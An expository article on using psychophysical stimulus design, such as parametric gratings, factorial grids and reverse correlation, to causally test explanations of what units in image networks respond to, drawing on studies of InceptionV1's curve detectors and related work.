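# Psychophysical stimulus design for causally testing explanations of neural network features

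## What a feature explanation claims and what would test it

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how an observer's perceptions depend on physical properties of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a light or the tilt of a line. Experimenters construct the stimuli themselves, so they know what changed between trials. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem, because a trained image classifier contains thousands of internal quantities that vary with the input image, and nobody chose what each one responds to. A *unit* is any such quantity whose response a researcher measures. It can be a single neuron, a channel (the copies of one neuron that apply the same weights at different places in the image), or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). A *feature explanation* states which property of the input makes a unit respond, for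 example "this unit detects curves".

Suppose a researcher runs a large collection of photographs through a classifier, sorts them by the response of one unit, and finds that most of the top fifty show clocks. The obvious explanation, that the unit detects clocks, is one of several that predict much the same fifty pictures. The unit might respond to curves, since clocks usually have round rims, or to numerals, or to short dark marks arranged around a center. It might even respond to something next to the clock, like the pale stone of a station tower.

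The rim, the numerals and the stone are *confounds*, properties that change together with the one under test and could explain the response instead. More photographs may not rule them out. Let the unit's response be r = a·D + b·C, where D is 1 if the picture contains a clock dial and C is 1 if it contains a round rim, and each is 0 otherwise. If every photograph has both or neither, the response is always a + b or zero. The data then determine only the sum a + b, so a pure dial detector (b = 0) and a pure rim detector (a = 0) fit equally well, however many such photographs are added. A picture of a dinner plate would distinguish them, because a plate has a round rim but no dial and the response to it would be b.

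### What top-activating examples leave open

The simplest way to explain a feature is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most, and this method remains common. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute many of its failures to the fact that the examples show only correlation. They add that the method often yields a plausible explanation even for arbitrarily chosen directions, which is a reason to be cautious about treating plausibility as evidence.

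An explanation can also depend on the dataset the examples come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took a neuron in the last layer of the language model BERT and read the sentences that activated it most. Within each dataset the sentences shared a clear pattern, but three datasets, one of them a corpus of books, suggested three different meanings. The most activating examples also don't represent the rest of the activation range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known learned bias that was revealed by examples with middling activations but not by the most activating ones. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), argue that someone could deliberately construct a network whose most activating natural images are misleading.

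One response is to make pictures instead of searching for them. In feature visualization, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's response. Olah and colleagues (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that this separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes. Their caption for one unit reads "Baseball—or stripes?" and for another, "Animal faces—or snouts?" The clock unit is ambiguous in the same way.

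The argument is reasonable but limited. If pixels change only when the change raises the response, whatever appears in the picture should have contributed. But unconstrained optimization produces high-frequency patterns that look like noise, so researchers add constraints that push the result toward natural images, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that strong constraints let misleading correlations back in. A single optimized picture may also show only one facet of what drives the unit. For one of their units, the first picture suggested the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different pictures, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better explanation. A spoon with a furry-looking texture also activated the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat a more extreme example from Ferenc Huszár, in which the search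 for an "optimal" input to a neuron that responds to images of random static may end at a plain gray square.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. Each copy had a square covered in a different place, and participants chose the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50%. Without references, people scored 60%, because some patches obviously hide more than others. Synthesized references raised this to about 67%, and ordinary photographs did practically as well. So feature visualization helps a little, but apparently no more than showing ordinary photographs, whose confounds it was supposed to remove.

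### Three causal questions

The explanation "This unit detects clocks" raises at least three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

- Does the input property drive the unit?
- Does the unit drive the network's output?
- Would this particular response have differed if one property of this particular input had differed?

Strictly read, a feature explanation covers only the link from input to unit. A unit could respond perfectly to dials but have no effect on later layers. It could also strongly affect the output even if everyone is wrong about what activates it. Researchers usually test the link from unit to output with *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from a run on another input and then measures the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the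 capital of France is" and sees which of them move the answer from "Paris" toward "Rome".

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort questions like these using the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder". Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. *Association* concerns which things occur together in observed data, such as whether knowing that a picture contains a clock improves a guess at the unit's response. *Intervention* concerns what happens when the experimenter sets a value. Pearl writes p(r | do(x := x′)) for the distribution of the response r when the experimenter sets the input to x′, whatever it would otherwise have been. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

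Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, that is an association, and it shows that the activations contain information about refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention, and the result holds for the prompts tested. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as which change in activation would have made the model refuse a prompt it had failed to refuse. Associations can be very misleading here. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that removing the information a classifier uses to identify parts of speech from BERT's activations barely reduced its ability to predict words.

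On this scheme, the two questions about what causes what require interventions, and the question about a particular response is a counterfactual. These two kinds of question are easy to confuse. Adding a clock might raise the unit's response on average over a thousand pictures, but in one photograph of a station hall the response may come entirely from an arched window, so removing the clock from that photograph would not change the response.

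Joshi and colleagues hold that answering a counterfactual question takes more than the power to intervene, because the researcher must also infer the background factors behind the original case and keep them fixed. This seems easier for a network with a fully recorded input than in medicine, where researchers can't rerun a patient's case. They can give the network the same picture with any chosen change and read the result. But the recorded input doesn't settle what the changed picture should contain. If a clock in the picture had not been there, the wall behind it might have been bare plaster, or someone might have hung a poster there. A question about what would have happened "had one property differed" therefore has a definite answer only after the researcher decides what stays the same.

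In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as overreach. Still, the verb "detects" can also imply more than the evidence supports.

### How psychophysics measures an observer

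Psychophysics got its name and many of its methods from Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860. In a basic experiment, an observer is shown a faint light many times at each of several fixed intensities, in random order, and reports each time whether it was visible. Plotting the proportion of "yes" answers against intensity gives the *psychometric function*, which typically climbs in an S-shape from near zero to near one. The *threshold* is the intensity at which the function reaches a proportion set by convention, often 50%. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* points out that no special threshold intensity exists in signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions.

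The curve is smooth because the observer is noisy. *Internal noise* is variation inside the observer, which differs each time even when the stimulus does not. *External noise* is variation that the experimenter adds to the stimulus, such as random speckle over a picture, and it repeats exactly when the picture repeats. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* uses a simple model of the two, in which the observer answers "yes" when d + ε exceeds zero. Here d depends only on the stimulus, and ε is drawn at random on every trial. Showing the same noisy pictures twice separates the two kinds of noise. If the answers to a picture differ between the two passes, the difference must come from ε, because d is the same both times.

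Such tests take a lot of work with people. In *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha, 2026), six observers each completed 6,020 trials. Every trial flashed a patch of noise for 8 milliseconds, and half of the patches contained faint vertical stripes. The experimenters measured sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of "yes" answers when the stripes were present, F is the proportion when they were absent, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. Subtracting z(F) keeps observers from scoring well just by saying "yes" often. The experimenters adjusted the stripes' contrast throughout to keep d′ between 1.2 and 1.8. Even so, d′ varied by about 0.21 with the phase of a brain rhythm just before the flash, though the effect was individually significant in only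 three of the six observers.

Two other ideas come from recordings of single neurons in animals. A *tuning curve* plots a neuron's response against one stimulus parameter, such as the orientation of a bar. A neuron's *receptive field* is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its response. Both ideas apply directly to units in an image network, but the psychometric function describes decisions, so in a network it describes the output, or the result of a yes-or-no rule that the researcher applies to a unit.

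### A network as the observer

A neural network is much easier to study than a brain. As Chris Olah notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), there is no recording noise or fatigue, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images, and other laboratories can study exactly the same neuron years later. The researcher can also read the network's weights and set any activation by hand. Image networks have fewer distinct neurons to examine because they reuse the same weights at every position. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, a widely studied classifier, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

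A network is also deterministic, or close to it. The same picture gives the same response, so two passes through the same stimuli agree completely and ε is zero. If the experimenter slowly raises the contrast of a fixed picture, the network's decision switches abruptly rather than becoming gradually more likely. The psychometric function is smooth only when the experimenter varies something else from trial to trial, such as added speckle or the background, and its steepness then depends partly on how much variation the experimenter added. A network's threshold can therefore measure something rather different from a person's threshold.

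Language models often give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation arises after the network has computed its probabilities, when each word is picked at random according to them. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains a remaining source. The calculation repeats exactly if the server processes exactly the same requests, but the number it processes together (the batch size) can change the rounding, and so the result. An experimenter can avoid this by running the model locally with a fixed batch size.

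### Why an edited image is not a clean intervention

When an experimenter paints a clock out of a photograph, the experimenter chooses the new pixels, regardless of where clocks usually hang. The edit is therefore an intervention, and if the unit's response falls, the edit caused the fall.

A feature explanation is about a property, but an edit changes pixels, which can alter several properties at once. Turning one gray pixel white raises the average brightness and the local contrast, and adds detail at both fine and coarse scales. Larger edits are worse. Zimmermann and colleagues covered parts of images with squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each filled with the average color of the area it covered. Placed over a clock, such a square removes the hands, the numerals and part of the rim together, and adds four straight edges. A dial detector and a curve detector would both respond less, so the drop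 would not distinguish them. The drop might even have little to do with what the square hid, since, as Sharkey and colleagues note, altered inputs can take a network outside the range of its training and produce unusual behavior. Text edits have the same problem. Replacing "clock" with "sundial" changes the word's length and frequency as well as its meaning.

The experimenter needs a set of edits with different side effects. For example, a square clock has a dial but no round rim, and a plain plate has the rim without the dial. If the unit responds to the square clock but not to the plate, the rim is a poor explanation and the dial is a better one, provided the two objects match in size, contrast and position.

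## Varying one stimulus property at a time and in combination

Photographs of square clocks and plain plates can separate the effect of a dial from that of a round rim, but a researcher has to find them, and real objects always differ in other ways. Drawing the stimuli gives much more control. A program generates a *parametric stimulus* from a few numbers, such as the orientation and radius of an arc, so an experimenter can change one and keep the others fixed.

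### Designing the experiment

Suppose the explanation to test is "this unit detects vertical stripes". Before measuring, the experimenter works out the tuning curve the explanation predicts. The response should peak when the stripes are vertical, fall as they tilt, and stay level when something irrelevant changes, such as the stripes' sideways position. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, read tuning curves this way: a peak means a neuron is selective for the property, and a flat curve means its response carries no information about the property. They also note that the method is limited because someone usually has to guess the property first. For example, a sweep of stripe orientations won't reveal that the unit responds even more strongly to fur.

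Researchers often write the predicted peak as a von Mises function, a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

r(θ) = b + A·exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1])

The response r equals b + A at the preferred orientation θ₀ and falls toward b on either side, more steeply when κ is larger. The formula multiplies the angle by 2 because stripes look the same after half a turn. An arc looks the same only after a full turn, so the formula for arcs omits the 2.

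Next, the experimenter needs a program that draws the stimuli. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, used a simple one to study networks that predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. It sets the brightness of the pixel at (x, y), from 0 for black to 1 for white, to

I(x, y) = 0.5 + (c/2)·sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

The result is a *grating*, a pattern of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. It has four parameters: orientation θ, contrast c, spatial frequency f (stripe cycles per pixel, higher for finer stripes) and phase φ, which shifts the stripes sideways.

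Varying one property of a grating can unintentionally change another. Lima and colleagues used images of 60 by 80 pixels, and their lowest spatial frequency was 0.01 cycles per pixel. One full cycle at that frequency takes 100 pixels, which is wider than the image, so the image shows gradual shading instead of stripes. Shifting the phase makes the whole image brighter or darker, and a unit that responds only to overall brightness would seem to prefer a particular phase. Averaging over all phases cancels the change in brightness, but an experimenter who used a single phase would have a confound.

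The range and step size also matter. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested vision transformers, image networks that cut the picture into square patches, using 36 orientations 5° apart. The responses of tuned units typically fell to half their maximum 15° to 40° from the peak, so steps of 45° could have missed a peak entirely. The number of patches limits how fine the stripes can be. If 14 patches span the image, at most seven stripe cycles can show up as differences from patch to patch, and finer stripes may look like coarser ones, an error called aliasing. Mohan and colleagues kept their gratings below this limit.

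### Why single sweeps miss interactions

The simplest plan is to pick a starting stimulus and sweep one parameter at a time from there. This works well if each parameter has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Here are the responses of an invented unit for which that isn't true:

| Orientation | Fine stripes | Medium stripes | Coarse stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (vertical) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
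| 45° | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90° (horizontal) | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An experimenter who starts from fine vertical stripes gets responses of 10, 2 and 2 when sweeping either orientation or stripe width, and would naturally conclude that the unit detects fine vertical stripes. An experimenter who starts from medium stripes at 45° gets two flat curves and concludes that the unit does not detect stripes. Neither tests coarse horizontal stripes, which a *full factorial grid* would include because it contains every combination of values.

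We can also use these numbers to calculate the *interaction effect*, which is the difference between the effect of making two changes together and the sum of their separate effects. Starting from fine vertical stripes, making the stripes coarse lowers the response by 8, and so does making them horizontal, so the separate effects sum to −16. Making both changes leaves the response at 10, where it started, so their joint effect is 0. The interaction effect is therefore 0 − (−16) = 16.

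Stimulus properties also interact in trained networks. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that only a small minority of units in AlexNet, an image classifier, preferred the same size for every shape.

A full grid grows quickly. Lima and colleagues chose 16 orientations, 16 phases, 8 spatial frequencies and 8 contrasts. Varying one property at a time would take 45 images, while the full grid would take 16,384, nearly three times the number of trials that each human observer completed in Pilipenko and colleagues' study. That many images are easy to run through a network, but with more parameters the grid would be hard to run even on a network. Lima and colleagues instead crossed orientation, phase and spatial frequency at full contrast, which took 2,048 images, and then varied contrast only at each unit's preferred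 orientation and frequency. This design can't show whether a unit prefers a different orientation when the stripes are faint.

### Turning responses into a fitted curve

A grid gives one response per image, and reducing these responses to a curve can hide the effect under study. For example, a unit might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. As a grating of orientation θ shifts in phase φ, the unit's response varies above and below its resting level as A(θ)·cos(φ − φ₀). The average over all phases is zero at every orientation, so a clearly orientation-tuned unit ends up with a flat tuning curve. Mohan and colleagues instead square the responses, average them over phase and take the square root, which gives A(θ)/√2 for this unit and keeps the peak. Lima and colleagues average the signed responses, so they may understate the tuning of units like this one.

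Choosing the best result from several sweeps can make even a unit with random responses look somewhat selective. Mohan and colleagues measured each unit's orientation curve at five spatial frequencies and kept the most selective curve. To correct for this choice, they shuffled the orientation labels on all five curves, again kept the most selective one, and repeated this many times. A unit counted as selective only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled results matched or beat the real one. Their main units were features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a model trained to express a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. With 2,048 features per layer, about 100 would pass this test by chance.

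A shuffle also destroys any smooth trend, so a unit can pass the shuffle test for an uninteresting reason, such as the pixel grid rendering stripes slightly differently at different angles. An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful second control. Mohan and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of one network and found that training increased the number of orientation-selective neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in the deep layers.

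Summary numbers can also mislead. A common selectivity index treats each response as an arrow pointing at twice the orientation angle, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the total length of the arrows. A tuning curve with one sharp peak gives a value near 1, but a curve with equal peaks at 0° and 90° gives 0 because the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. When Tripp rotated pictures of a shoe, a banana and other objects, most of the AlexNet units had tuning curves with several peaks, so it is worth plotting the curves before trusting the index.

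Finally, showing that a stimulus property is the right description of what a unit detects requires comparing its fit with that of another plausible account. *TAVAE* (2026), which presents a network model of the visual cortex, fitted each unit's grating responses with a von Mises function (a bell curve for angles) and with a constant. It classed a unit as orientation-selective if the von Mises function's R², the share of variance explained, was higher by at least 0.5, and 1,415 of 1,799 units qualified. The best-fitting constant always has an R² of zero, so this criterion only requires the bell curve to explain at least half the variance. Meeting it shows that orientation affects a unit's responses, but not that orientation is the right description of what the unit detects.

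### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The curve detectors are probably the best characterized neurons in InceptionV1, according to Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Much of what researchers know about them comes from a 2020 investigation of ten neurons in one early layer, called 3b. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether individual neurons represent meaningful properties of images at all. Curves looked like a good test case, since they are only a modest step up from the edges that nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and they are easy to draw. The investigators made four claims:

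- **Causality:** the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that merely accompanies curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to many kinds of curves, over a wide range of radii, and largely ignore color, brightness and texture.
- **Purity:** they have no important second function.
- **Family:** together they cover curves of every orientation.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons, 3b:379, showed clocks, so photographs alone left it unclear whether the neuron responded to curves or to clocks. To get beyond the top examples, one investigator labeled more than 800 photographs from across the neuron's activation range without seeing the activations. Photographs with clear curves mostly had high activations, and unrelated photographs mostly had low ones. Because strong activations are rare, the investigators also weighted photographs by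 their contribution to the neuron's average activation. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The investigators attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images, since they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" photographs when they looked more closely. They may be right, but they are partly using the explanation to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

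The investigators then rotated photographs that activated the neurons. Each neuron's response peaked at its preferred orientation and fell off on either side, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose. Most other properties of a photograph are harder to change alone. Making a wheel's rim curve more tightly, for example, changes much else in the picture. So they drew their own curves, covering a grid of orientations and radii.

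The drawings activated neurons surprisingly strongly, some to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average over the dataset. Changes in color or brightness made little difference. The grid also showed an interaction between orientation and radius. A neuron responded to only a narrow range of orientations for nearly straight curves but a wide range for tightly bent ones, because a tighter curve contains more orientations and a full circle contains all of them. Varying orientation at a single radius would have made the neuron's tolerance look fixed.

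The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and weakly even to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with an edge in roughly the right direction. The investigators tested this with angles made of two straight lines. The neurons responded along two bands on the grid, one for each line of the angle, where that line matched the direction of the preferred curve. The responses were strongest where the bands met, which is where the angle looks most like that curve. The investigators then rounded the corner in steps until it became an arc, and the peak response rose at every step. If any edge in the right direction were enough, rounding the corner should have made little difference. This is good evidence for the curve explanation, although it only compares curves with angles and the shapes between them.

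In places, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The investigators took this as a sign that the neurons are fragile, and saw the same problem in edge-detecting neurons as early as the network's second layer. A coarse sweep can therefore give a misleadingly smooth or jagged curve, depending on where its steps fall. Repeating part of the sweep in much finer steps would reveal the problem. Averaging over tiny random shifts of the drawing would then give a steadier estimate of the overall trend.

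### What the causal claim rested on

The drawn curves served mainly as evidence of generality, while the evidence for causality came from feature visualization and attribution. Feature visualization produced curves for these neurons even when it was set to produce varied pictures. The attribution method multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to show how much that neuron contributed to the response to a particular picture.

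Drawn curves seem to be more direct causal evidence than optimized pictures or attribution, because the experimenter sets the orientation or radius, keeps the other parameters fixed and sees the response change. The angle series is also a better test of causality than of generality, since it rules out a specific alternative. An optimized picture contains many properties at once. The pictures for the curve detectors had a curve, opposite colors on its two sides, and small lines perpendicular to it, like the marks on a clock's rim. The optimization doesn't show how much each of these contributes. Attribution is exact for the step from one layer to the next, but it explains the response in terms of earlier neurons, whose own meaning also needs testing.

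*Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos and colleagues, gives more direct evidence against using feature visualization as proof. They built a small circuit whose output responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization showed a donut. They also found that, through the first two thirds of an unaltered InceptionV1's layers, activations for a visualization of an output class differed from activations for photographs of that class about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. This test covered units in the last layer, so it doesn't show that the curve pictures were misleading. But Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring hypotheses, not for confirming them.

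Image optimization is useful for exploration because it doesn't depend on the experimenter's guess about which properties matter. The neurons' preference for small perpendicular lines appeared in the optimized images, but it could not have appeared in a grid that varied only orientation and radius. A new sweep could test that preference by varying the number and length of the lines.

### Reusing the curves on other units

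Other researchers can reuse a set of parametric stimuli on other units and compare the results directly. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the weights behind the curve detectors and used what they learned to build a small network by hand. They showed both networks the same drawn curves, and the hand-built neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that they understood how the original neurons handle clean curves, though the two networks might still respond differently to photographs.

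The same stimuli later revealed a weakness in the family claim. At some orientations, none of the ten neurons in 3b responded strongly, and neurons that respond to curves in two quite different orientations only partly filled these gaps. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many features as neurons on the part of the layer that contains the curve detectors, then tested its features with the 2020 grid. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps. The network therefore seems to represent some of the missing orientations in combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons.

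Gorton also examined one of the "double curve" neurons. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: two that each detected a single curve and one that still detected both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a flaw of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of the single-curve features rose, as expected if the double-curve feature were a flaw.

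Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic test. Some features might fill a gap by chance, since there are eight times as many features as neurons. Running the same grid on an equal number of random directions, or on an autoencoder trained on an untrained network, would show how often that happens. Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalization step, which significantly changed the model's behavior. Anyone repeating a published sweep should first check for such differences.

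### Grating grids in newer networks

Lima and colleagues applied their grating grid to eight networks that had learned to predict neural activity from the same videos, recorded as three mice ran freely. The networks differed only in the part that processes each frame, and the researchers treated each of that part's 108 outputs as a unit. On average, the units were moderately selective for orientation (about 0.3 on the index from 0 to 1) and preferred coarse stripes, with about one cycle every eight pixels. Both results were broadly compatible with measurements from mice, even though the networks had not been trained on gratings.

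They summarized each unit's response to contrast with a standard curve, the Naka–Rushton function:

R(c) = R₀ + R_max·cⁿ/(cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

R₀ is the response at zero contrast, R_max is the maximum change in response, and C₅₀ is the contrast at which the unit reaches half of that change. The exponent n sets how steeply the curve rises. Lima and colleagues trained a simple readout on each network to detect faint striped patches. Networks with higher C₅₀ values did better, with a correlation of 0.83, even though a low C₅₀ means that a unit already responds well to faint stripes. The study covered only eight architectures and didn't intervene on the units, so it doesn't show that C₅₀ causes good detection.

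In most of the vision transformers that Mohan and colleagues tested, orientation influenced the overall pattern of activity most strongly in the early or middle layers and less in later ones. But a linear readout could recover the orientation of a grating very accurately from every layer. So a late layer may still carry orientation information even if each of its units has a fairly flat orientation curve.

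### The objection that drawn stimuli are unnatural

Most image classifiers learn from photographs, which contain few isolated arcs and gratings, so a unit's response to a drawing may be weak evidence of what the unit does in normal use. Vision scientists have had the same argument about brains. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) accepts that any theory of vision has to predict responses to natural scenes, but distinguishes that goal from using natural scenes as experimental stimuli.

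There is some evidence for this worry. Virgili and Marre write that a standard model of retinal neurons, which sums weighted pixels and applies a threshold, often works well for simple stimuli but fails for natural scenes. They add that types of neurons that respond alike to simple patterns can respond differently to natural ones. The organizers of the Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* symposium similarly warn about models based only on simple stimuli, though they also see a problem with relying on natural stimuli alone.

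Artificial networks respond to drawings, sometimes strongly. Tripp used 12 pairs of complex and simplified pictures from research on monkeys, such as a striped cat and two striped balls. Among the AlexNet units that responded most strongly to a complex picture, a substantial fraction often responded at least as strongly to its simplified version. But very few of the units that responded strongly to a person in a lab coat also responded strongly to the simplified version, a black circle above a white one. Strong responses aren't conclusive either, because a drawn curve that raises a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above average may be pushing the neuron far beyond the range in which it usually works.

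A better reply is to check the result on natural images. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, show how much this check can change a conclusion. They presented AlexNet with 362 white silhouettes on a black background, previously used to study monkey neurons. They fitted each unit's responses with the product of two bell curves, one for how sharply the outline bends and one for where on the outline the bend lies. The fits passed the usual controls. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.07 for 99% of units, and after shuffling it was below 0.07 for 99% of units. In an untrained network, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest values seen in the trained network.

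One unit in the second layer appeared to detect a sharp corner pointing to the upper left, with a correlation of 0.78, but the photographs that activated it most contained lines at a particular orientation, whether or not they outlined an object. The unit had responded to the pointed silhouettes because they also had long edges leading up to the corner. Since the silhouettes always showed the corner and the edges together, even an excellent fit could not reveal this confound.

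In the third to fifth layers, the results for photographs more often matched those for silhouettes. One unit responded most to the rounded lower edges of light objects, often dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last three layers, the best photograph produced a response at least four times as strong as the best silhouette did, and more than eight times as strong in the output layer, so shape probably explains only part of what drives those units.

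Pospisil and colleagues looked mainly at the photographs that raised or lowered each unit's response the most, so their check has the weaknesses of any method that relies on extreme examples. A more demanding check repeats the whole sweep on natural images, which is fairly easy for orientation. The experimenter rotates photographs that activate the unit to varying degrees, plots the responses, and compares the location and width of the peak with those from the drawings. Rotating a photograph leaves blank corners, which can be avoided by starting with a larger picture and cropping it after the rotation, as Mohan and colleagues did when preparing photographs for their autoencoders. The 2020 study included a check of this kind, and its rotated photographs gave the same result as the drawn curves: each neuron has one preferred orientation. For properties such as radius, the best available substitute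 may be to edit real photographs, though edits have side effects.

In a later layer, 4a, the 2020 researchers also found a neuron that was much better described as detecting circles tilted in depth than as detecting curves. The drawings alone would have been misleading, because the neuron responded to drawn curves that faced upward and, less neatly, to curves at two other angles, which made it look like an untidy curve detector. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle.

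## How reverse correlation recovers a template from random noise

Reverse correlation requires less guessing about which properties matter than a sweep of drawn curves, which tests only the properties someone thought to vary. The experimenter adds random noise to a picture, records the response, repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise, and then uses the responses to work out which parts of the noise affected them. For a simple enough observer, this recovers the *template*, the pattern of weights the observer uses to score an input. When the response is a choice between two categories, psychologists call the resulting map a *classification image*.

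### From tones to lines

*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) traces the method to a 1965 student project in hearing research, in which listeners reported whether noise contained a faint tone. The plan was to tape the sounds and look for physical differences between trials with different answers, but the tone was too faint to find in the digitized recordings. Ahumada narrowed the band of noise, played the same tape repeatedly and averaged the ratings, which reduced the effect of the listeners' internal noise. The ratings correlated best with the output of a narrow filter around the tone's frequency on trials with a tone, and with that of a wider filter on trials without one, a difference that a listener with a single fixed filter would not produce.

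Computer-generated noise allowed a much finer analysis in the 1970s, because experimenters knew exactly how much energy each sound contained at each frequency. *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) summarizes and replicates the result. Listeners gave the most weight to energy at the tone's frequency. They gave negative weight to energy at frequencies above and below it and to energy just before the tone, which means that energy there made them less likely to report a tone.

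Ahumada's first visual classification image followed in 1996. Two lines lay end to end, and the right one was either level with the left one or a pixel higher. An ideal observer would put weight only on the right side, since the left line never moved. Ahumada was the only observer, and after 1,600 trials his image had weights on both sides. He took this to mean that he had to compare the two lines, probably because he was uncertain of their exact position. That uncertainty would also explain why the image was so blurred.

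### The linear observer

The standard account of these experiments is the *linear observer*, which computes one number per trial:

s = (I + N + Z)·T

I is the signal, which is either picture A or picture B. N is the external noise, Z is the internal noise, and T is the template. The dot means multiplying the two patterns pixel by pixel and adding the products. The observer answers "A" if s exceeds a fixed criterion and "B" otherwise.

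The length of T can be set to 1, because doubling every weight and the criterion changes no answers. If σ_N and σ_Z are the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise at each pixel, then s varies from trial to trial with standard deviation √(σ_N² + σ_Z²). The observer's sensitivity is

d′ = (I_A − I_B)·T / √(σ_N² + σ_Z²)

This is the same d′ that psychologists compute from hits and false alarms.

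Some parts of a neural network fit the model exactly, with Z equal to zero. A first-layer neuron at one position computes a weighted sum of pixels before any nonlinear step, and in a network without nonlinear steps, units in every layer do the same. A unit gives a graded response instead of an answer, so the researcher has to set the criterion, for instance by counting every response above the unit's median as "A".

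### Why the averages point along the template

When the noise on a trial happens to be bright where the template is positive and dark where it is negative, s rises and an "A" answer becomes more likely. The average of the noise fields that precede "A" answers should therefore look a little like the template.

With white Gaussian noise, the average noise on "A" trials is exactly proportional to the template. The pixel values in *white* noise are independent and have the same variance, and *Gaussian* means that they follow a bell curve. Ahumada's proof treats a noise field of m pixels as a point in a space with m axes and rotates the axes until the first one lies along the template. White Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so its coordinates on the new axes are still independent, with the same variance. Only the first coordinate affects the answer, so selecting the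 "A" trials shifts the average of that coordinate and leaves the averages of the others at zero.

Structural biologists often search very noisy images for faint molecules by selecting patches that correlate with a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) applies this search to pure white noise, and the average of the selected patches closely matches the template. A biologist could mistake this average for a real molecule. Reverse correlation relies on the same mathematics, but its template is unknown and the goal is to recover it.

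### What goes wrong with other kinds of noise

If neighboring pixels tend to brighten together, the average is proportional to Σ·T, where Σ is the table of covariances between pixels. Consider two pixels whose noise has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a unit that uses only the first, so that T = (1, 0). The average noise before an "A" answer is proportional to (1, 0.8). The second pixel appears to matter almost as much as the first, although the unit ignores it, so it is a confound like the clock's rim.

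Multiplying each noise field by the inverse of Σ before averaging removes the error. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* uses this correction and describes the resulting estimate as unbiased if the observer is linear. However, where the noise barely varies, the trials contain little evidence about the weights, and the inverse magnifies any error there. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* attributes the more variable classification images in its most heavily filtered conditions to this instability.

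Photographs can't simply replace the noise, because they are both correlated and non-Gaussian, and correcting for the correlations fixes only part of the problem. According to *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, reverse correlation gives the right answer for any distribution of stimuli if the response is a linear function of the stimulus, but the non-Gaussian structure of natural scenes invalidates it for a neuron with a nonlinear response. A yes-or-no criterion is a nonlinearity of this kind.

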